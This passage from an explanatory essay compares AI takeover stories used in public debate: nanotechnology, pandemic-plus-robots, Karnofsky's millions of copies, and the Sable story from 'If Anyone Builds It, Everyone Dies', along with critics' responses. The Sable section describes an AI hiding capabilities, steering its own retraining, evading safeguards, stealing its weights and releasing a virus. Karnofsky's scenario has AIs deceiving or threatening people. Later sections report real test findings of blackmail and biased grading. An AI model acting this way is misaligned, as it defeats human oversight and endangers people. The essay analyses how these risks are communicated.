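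Yudkowsky gave two reasons for not adopting this. First, a pandemic would leave the AI with nobody to run its computers and no manufacturing of its own. By this time he preferred a scenario in which the AI repurposed algae, which already copy themselves and run on sunlight, to build enough computing hardware to keep it going after everyone had died. Second, he worried that pandemics would make people think of film plots in which the heroes defeat the disease and hunt down the AI's hidden lair, when he wanted them to understand that "in real life you just fall over dead".

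Sourbut accepted the point about manufacturing but noted that the Twitter post under discussion had been explicitly about killing people. He thought that nanomachines also made some people think of films. His solution was to keep several scenarios ready, including some in which the AI waits until people have built largely self-sustaining data centres and plenty of capable robots. A speaker with several examples can pick one that the listener finds less objectionable and will seem less attached to any of them.

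When people were very sceptical of nanotechnology but insisted on a concrete example, Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, sometimes described a pandemic that killed everyone except a small group whom the AI kept alive and dependent on it. The survivors would maintain the AI's hardware and start building a new industrial base. His listeners seemed to find this more convincing than nanotechnology and less like science fiction.

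By his own account, he had tried it on fewer than ten people. They had already balked at nanotechnology, so their reactions can't show how the two stories would compare with an audience hearing about the danger for the first time. He also judged for himself whether he had convinced them. But this is one of the few reports in the debate of anyone telling both kinds of story and seeing how people reacted, and it concerns the listeners whom the critics were most afraid of losing.

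Bushnaq also answered the worry about sounding like a film. In his conversations, people often understood that the heroes' victory in a film doesn't mean they would win in real life, and they accepted this more readily than any story with a hint of Drexler's nanotechnology. He thought it was more important to keep the main example out of a fierce technical debate than to avoid resembling a film.

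### Ordinary robots

A commenter called roha asked why Yudkowsky preferred a story of certain death that people found implausible to a likelier one they could believe. Roha expected listeners to test any story. If they decided that people could prevent or survive one attack, the speaker could describe others just as plausible. Roha thought this objection would be a smaller problem than experts examining the main example and calling it far-fetched.

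Roha proposed that an AI could sustain itself with machines much like existing ones. Yudkowsky at first replied that a moderately intelligent AI could not rebuild a collapsed world economy with existing robots, though one well-directed algae cell could. But when roha asked about a superintelligence, Yudkowsky said he rather expected that it could do so with existing robots. Roha concluded that they agreed, and that an AI might therefore decide to get rid of humanity long before it could build nanotechnology.

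This was a large concession because if a superintelligence could rebuild industry with existing robots, Yudkowsky didn't need nanotechnology to explain how it would survive. Nanotechnology would still make the takeover faster and harder to see coming.

The robot scenario is also disputed, and it is much more believable if AI systems have already automated the economy. In another LessWrong discussion, one commenter thought an AI could start again with a single solar-powered chip and a remotely operated robot that could build more robots and scavenge parts. Another replied that such equipment depends on modern industry and would stop working within weeks or months without it. Unless AI systems had automated the economy before the attack, this commenter expected recovery to take at least 300 to 3,000 years, partly because the surviving AIs would have so little computing power.

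Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had told a story of that kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes. He knew that many people found the idea of AI going to war with humans "comical and wild" and wanted to make it feel serious. He mentioned the usual argument, in which a superintelligence invents overwhelming weapons, then argued that the danger doesn't depend on it.

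In Karnofsky's example, the AI can do any intellectual task about as well as a person working remotely, but no better. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so its makers could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. That would be more than a hundred times the number of active and reserve personnel in the US armed forces. The copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more efficiently, until there were billions of them. He compared them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who were trying to bring down civilisation over the internet.

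Karnofsky answered the natural objection that people could switch off the servers. He thought the AIs could first acquire a headquarters by recruiting, deceiving or threatening people, who would rent property and machines for them. They might also take over a company's servers while appearing to do its work. Meanwhile, businesses and armies would be giving AI systems control of robots and weapons because doing so was useful. He expected some warning signs, but noted that civil wars have them too and can still break out quickly when one side sees its chance.

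He reached that conclusion by assuming that the AIs want to overthrow humanity and will cooperate to do it, and he left the reasons for later posts. A sceptic can dispute that assumption without knowing any chemistry.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, also accepted much of the warning without relying on the nanotechnology scenario. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), a reply to *AGI Ruin*, begins by agreeing that powerful AI systems have a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity" and that people may not agree about the danger until it is already serious. In the comments, he put the risk of losing control this way nearer 20% than 99.99%, with extinction somewhat less likely. A commenter under bhauth's reply pointed out that Christiano had elsewhere described how people might lose control of AI without mentioning biology or nanotechnology.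 The commenter thought Yudkowsky's scenarios required a bigger leap from an audience than Christiano's did.

Christiano himself was less sure that a calmer presentation was better. He said Yudkowsky's list made rhetorical and teaching points that neither he nor others were making, and that he could see the case for and against its more extreme tone.

### Comparing the routes

A speaker can also decline to name a route and say only that a much cleverer opponent would find one. This gives three options.

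| Route | Does it explain how the AI survives? | Does it rest on disputed science? | Does it suggest an easy defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology | Yes. The machines build their own power supply and computers. | Yes, heavily. | Not if the attack comes without warning. |
| Pandemic plus robots | Yes, if robots or surviving workers can keep industry going. | Less, but people dispute how quickly machines could replace human industry. | Yes. People think of medical precautions, limits on robots and switching the AI off. |
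| No particular route | No. | No. | No, but it gives the listener nothing to picture. |

The nanotechnology scenario does best on the questions Yudkowsky cared about most, but the question that troubled his critics is the one where it does worst. Its advantage of being hard to defend against depends on how the technology arrives. One commenter expected many groups to develop nanotechnology gradually, which would give people time to build defences alongside the weapons.

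A warning that names no takeover route avoids every technical dispute, but it doesn't answer a listener who asks how a computer could kill anyone. Torres had already compared such an AI to magic, and a commenter under bhauth's reply warned against trusting a theory that no future observation could count against.

The scenario that combines a pandemic with robots seems the best choice for a listener who wants an example but doubts nanotechnology. Its weak point is the claim that machines could take over from human industry, but people can discuss that claim using what they already know about factories and supply chains. The speaker has to explain why each defence might fail, but the conversation is then about whether people could stop an AI. For a general audience, Karnofsky's version has the further advantage that the AI doesn't need to start a pandemic.

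The choice of story may also change what people ask for, as someone in leplen's thread had warned. A commenter under bhauth's reply argued that measures against Yudkowsky's sudden takeover would have almost nothing in common with measures against the gradual loss of control that Christiano described. Sourbut admitted that a listener told about pandemics might decide that watching for biological hazards was enough. Someone persuaded by a story about robots might ask for limits on which machines AI systems may control. Neither person would necessarily support the worldwide halt that Yudkowsky proposes.

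## Takeover routes in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies and the response to it

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a short book for newcomers to the subject. In its takeover story, the AI attacks with an engineered disease, and self-copying machines appear only after the AI has won.

### The argument that comes before the story

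Yudkowsky and Soares argue that people would lose to a superintelligence even if nobody can say how. Jakub Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the legal site Lawfare, quotes their comparison with a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. James Ball (2025), in *The end is nigh*, a review for The Spectator, describes another of their comparisons, in which the Aztecs confidently await the Spanish without knowing that guns exist. This goes further than Yudkowsky's older comparison with Stockfish, because someone who loses to a chess program knows every legal move, while the Aztecs could not have listed the ways they might lose.

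Soares took the same approach in an interview with Spencer Greenberg, host of the Clearer Thinking podcast, leaving it to the listener to ask for a route. When Greenberg (2025), in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?*, asked for the basic argument, Soares said that developers grow AI systems rather than craft them. He said that very capable systems with strange drives would rearrange the world for their own purposes, and "we die as a side effect". He then offered five questions to discuss next, the last of which was how the AI would kill people. Greenberg asked instead why the helpfulness of today's chatbots should not give people hope, and they went on to talk about training. Yudkowsky, by contrast, had told his hosts on Bankless in 2023 about the beaker and the diamondoid bacteria.

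### How Sable takes over

The book gives an example of a takeover, which takes up three chapters. In it, a company called Galvanic has built an AI called Sable, which has a long-term memory, reasons mostly in strings of numbers rather than words, and thinks better the more chips it runs on. Galvanic runs Sable on 200,000 chips for sixteen hours to work on a batch of mathematics problems. By the authors' estimate, a person would need about fourteen thousand years to think that many thoughts.

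During the night, Sable's thinking drifts into a form that Galvanic's safeguards don't recognise. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares this to an alarm that reacts to thoughts about gods throwing lightning bolts but misses thoughts about electricity and air pressure. Sable could prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics, but holds back to avoid attention. It solves some easier problems in a way that will make Galvanic's next round of training strengthen the thoughts Sable wants to keep.

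Sable then steals its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and runs a copy where nobody is watching. It gains access to biological laboratories and builds a version of itself that specialises in biomedicine. According to The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable releases a virus that spreads easily and seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, and people turn to the AI for cures. In Kraus's summary, Sable becomes a true superintelligence only after the pandemic has started. It then invents microscopic factories that copy themselves, covers the Earth with power plants and solar panels, and sends probes into space.

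Ball writes that Sable kills off humanity with a "mega-cancer". Kraus describes a plague that lasts for years, so the deaths can't all happen at once, but neither reviewer gives a death toll. A slow disease avoids Yudkowsky's 2023 objection to pandemics, that the AI would have nobody left to run its computers. People who need an AI to treat their cancer have a strong reason to keep the data centres running, and by the time Sable no longer needs these people, it can build its own power supply. Bushnaq's earlier version, in which the AI keeps a few dependent survivors, worked in much the same way.

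### Where the nanotechnology went

One reader, who had followed research on Drexler's ideas since the 1990s, was pleased that Yudkowsky had "dropped" exotic nanotechnology as his main threat. Sable, the AI in the book's story, does win without it. Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for Asterisk magazine, had teased the authors for including a "Yudkowsky classic", "tiny molecular machines with the strength of diamond". Max Harms of MIRI replied in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025) that nanotechnology "plays no role in the AI's takeover whatsoever", except for the transistors in Sable's computers and the drugs and viruses it develops. Collier and Harms are both right, because the machines are in the story but arrive too late to affect who wins.

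Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their minds about nanotechnology, however. In *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an answer on the book's website, they say that they deliberately wrote a takeover in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom, and that their argument doesn't need it. But they still think a superintelligence would most likely work out something at least as powerful as nanotechnology, "and then humanity just loses". They also retell the old ending, with replicators that people breathe in and botulinum toxin as the poison.

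Yudkowsky and Soares no longer use nanotechnology in their argument, but they still expect it, and they make the full case for it only on the website. The online version is more careful than the wording that annoyed chemists in 2023. It begins with the machinery inside living things, such as the tiny rotor that generates power in the body. Next come algae, which are microscopic solar-powered factories that can double their numbers in less than a day, and diamond appears only later. Yudkowsky and Soares still say that "static cling" holds folded proteins together, but they add in a note that the backbone of a protein is covalently linked. In another note, they admit that diamond is more fragile than iron.

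Leplen's LEGO comparison also appears here, but the authors expect a superintelligence to find a way to place each brick by hand. They call this their best guess, arguing that the problem mostly requires thinking and that the testing need not take long. Titotal would disagree, but someone who shares titotal's doubts can now read the whole book without having to decide who is right.

### A retelling for video

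80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers tackling global problems, retold the Sable story in a video of about 40 minutes. The video's companion page, *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?*, links to a list of the changes. That list, AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and the retelling, gives simplicity and similarity to current AI systems as the two main reasons for them.

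The video's Sable reasons in words and runs as many separate copies, whereas the book's Sable is a single mind spread across all the chips. It also retrains itself directly, which is easier to explain than an AI that secretly steers its maker's next round of training. The pandemic no longer comes in several waves. The video's makers said they wanted to show that a dangerous situation might not require any major breakthrough in how AI works, and that they were not criticising the book's realism.

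None of the eight changes the makers describe in detail concerns molecular machines, and the virus is still there. They mostly simplified the workings of the AI or brought them closer to the present. They relied on their own judgement about what viewers would follow, and 80,000 Hours has not published a comparison of how viewers reacted to the two versions.

### Objections to the technology and the speed

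Few reviewers objected to a particular technology. Kraus came closest, writing that microscopic self-replicating factories might be "far from a piece of cake", especially for an AI only moderately better than people. But he mostly doubted that Sable would get past each obstacle. He suggested that AI companies could protect their models better, biological laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap AI systems could read other systems' outputs and emails for signs of plotting. He also found it hard to believe that a plague could last for years without anyone suspecting an AI.

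This is a drawback of the new route. A slow epidemic gives people time to investigate, which they would not have if everyone died in the same second, and a reader can think of defences at every stage. Still, Kraus was arguing about laboratory security and monitoring, which governments can act on, and he concluded that even a small chance of extinction was arguably too high.

Collier raised doubts about the biology later, when she answered Harms in the comments. She said the biologists she had consulted were all extremely sceptical that anyone could do such bioengineering without many rounds of slow real-world experiments. Titotal had said much the same about nanotechnology. Replacing nanotechnology with biology therefore didn't settle the dispute about how much a clever AI could do without a laboratory, but it moved the dispute to a field where the basic weapon certainly exists, since viruses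 can spread and cause cancer.

Her review had focused on the speed of AI progress. She complained that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a fast takeoff but spend only two sentences of the introduction on it. A fast takeoff is a rapid jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is far better. If progress is continuous, she argued, people will have more than one chance to learn how to control such systems. Harms replied that Yudkowsky and Soares had designed the story to avoid assuming a fast takeoff, since Sable doesn't improve itself much until it controls the planet. He added that failures with weaker AI systems would be useful but would not give anyone experience with a system strong enough to take over.

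Clara Collier then conceded that she had overstated the role of runaway self-improvement, but maintained that the story still depends on a sudden jump, since Sable wakes up overnight able to escape and take over the world within months. Another commenter objected that Sable's thoughts were not new, because the book says that AI models had been caught thinking about how to avoid retraining as early as 2024. The commenter said the difference was that Sable was clever enough to succeed. Collier asked why, in that case, the lessons from those earlier models would not help to contain Sable.

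A third commenter corrected one of her details but thought a repaired version of her point held up, since Sable does develop a new way of thinking that makes it more capable and defeats the safeguards at the same time. That seems right about the story, but it doesn't mean the argument depends on a sudden jump, because safeguards can also fail gradually.

Other readers had trouble at the same point. The Argument's reviewer thought a superintelligence could certainly defeat humanity, and compared human plans to contain one to five-year-olds planning a cookie raid. The reviewer found the idea that a company might "stumble into superintelligence overnight" weakest. *Book review*, a post on LessWrong, also doubted that superintelligence would emerge as suddenly as the authors expect. Harms could fairly say that Sable is not yet a superintelligence when it releases the virus, but The Argument describes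 it as one. If a sympathetic reviewer missed the distinction, many ordinary readers probably will too, and they won't notice the authors' restraint.

### Whether it still sounded like science fiction

Ball described *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* as a blend of "third-rate sci-fi, low-grade tech analysis" and bad geopolitics. He knew that Sable kills people with a cancer, and he did not mention molecular machines. The Argument called the Sable chapters a "sci-fi parable" but accepted their main point. A reviewer for The Listener, a New Zealand magazine, remarked that warnings about artificial superintelligence had appeared in science fiction for more than 100 years. That complaint would apply to any takeover route, because it is about the idea of machines destroying humanity.

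Much of the irritation was with the parables that open each chapter. Ball thought they had "all the verve and depth of a school play about road safety". In one, gods compete on behalf of tigers and redwoods, and in another, alien birds care about the number of stones in their nests. The pseudonymous reviewer jdp, in *jdp reviews IABIED*, credited the authors with dropping some of MIRI's old jargon, including the AI that turns everything into paperclips. But jdp thought that nobody announces a real emergency with "once upon a time", and that the parables made the book feel like fiction even when the subject was real.

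Critics therefore still used the phrase "science fiction" even though the weapon was familiar. The familiar weapon may have made them use it less, or with less conviction, but this can't be checked because nobody reviewed a version of the book in which diamondoid bacteria did the killing. Tastes also varied, and Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who disagreed with the book about how much people could do to reduce the risk along the way, wrote in *I enjoyed most of IABIED* that he really liked the writing throughout.

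### Stories in place of evidence

Some critics objected that the Sable story took up space they wanted for evidence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025) noted that the story fills one of the book's three parts, and that the chapter meant to explain why AI systems would have alien goals spends about 800 words on a conversation between two aliens and more than 1,400 on another imaginary AI. They found almost no experimental research in that chapter. They wanted the theory to predict something about present systems that an experiment could show to be wrong, though they did not ask for proof that a hostile superintelligence already exists.

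Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have a stake in the answer, because they founded Mechanize and say critics tell them the company's work will destroy the world. Their point about the book is still reasonable. Online, Yudkowsky and Soares do list real misbehaviour, including an AI model that blackmailed someone in a test and others that drove users to delusion. Barnett and colleagues replied that blackmail and flattery are human failings rather than alien ones. A commenter on their essay argued that the most dangerous behaviour might appear only in very capable systems, so its absence now proves little. That may be true, but it won't persuade readers already suspicious of a theory that no present observation can contradict.

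Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* made a related complaint without discussing nanotechnology or disease. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* defines intelligence as predicting and steering the world, and the reviewer thought this assumed the conclusion, since an economist can understand a market without directing it. The reviewer also claimed that language models cannot act in the world. The Argument had already pointed out that companies were building AI agents, some of which ran vending machines or persuaded people to give them money.

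An experiment might satisfy these critics, though a better takeover story would not have. Changing Lanes' *Book Review* complained that the book never shows why a capable AI would come to want things. When the newsletter reposted the review, the reviewer added that a report from the AI company Anthropic suggested this might be starting to happen. Anthropic had asked AI models to grade transcripts. The models gave good grades about 74% of the time when a bad grade would supposedly lead to punishment for the transcript's author, but only 3% of the time when a good grade would. They seemed to be trying to prevent the punishment, which nobody had asked them to do. This made the reviewer less sure of the original objection, even though the result had nothing to do with how an AI might take over.

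### What is known about audiences

Scott Alexander, in the Astral Codex Ten Podcast's *Book Review* (2025), observed that both sides in the argument about presentation sincerely hold their views and also think those views make for better publicity. Moderates in AI safety, he noted, believe a cautious message keeps academics, companies and governments listening, while MIRI believes people are tired of cautious messages and would respond to a blunt one. The Argument's reviewer admitted to having no idea who was right.

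No published experiment seems to have settled the dispute by telling similar groups different takeover stories and comparing their reactions. A useful experiment would give everyone the same general argument from the same speaker, then add nanotechnology for some, an engineered disease for others and no route for the rest. It would have to measure trust in the speaker as well as worry about AI, since critics mainly fear that the nanotechnology story reduces trust. It would also need enough scientists to show whether they react differently from other people.

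Bushnaq's conversations with fewer than ten people are still among the closest things to a comparison. Book reviews are a poor substitute because reviewers are paid or inclined to find fault, and many who reviewed this book had known the authors' views for years. People inside the movement were aware of this. *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, a semi-outsider review* was posted after its writer saw several people on LessWrong wonder how outsiders were responding to the book. Even this reviewer had long read blogs close to the movement.

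Opinion polls can show how many people outside the dispute worry about AI, but not which story, if any, made them worry. Many respondents may never have heard of Sable or of diamondoid bacteria.
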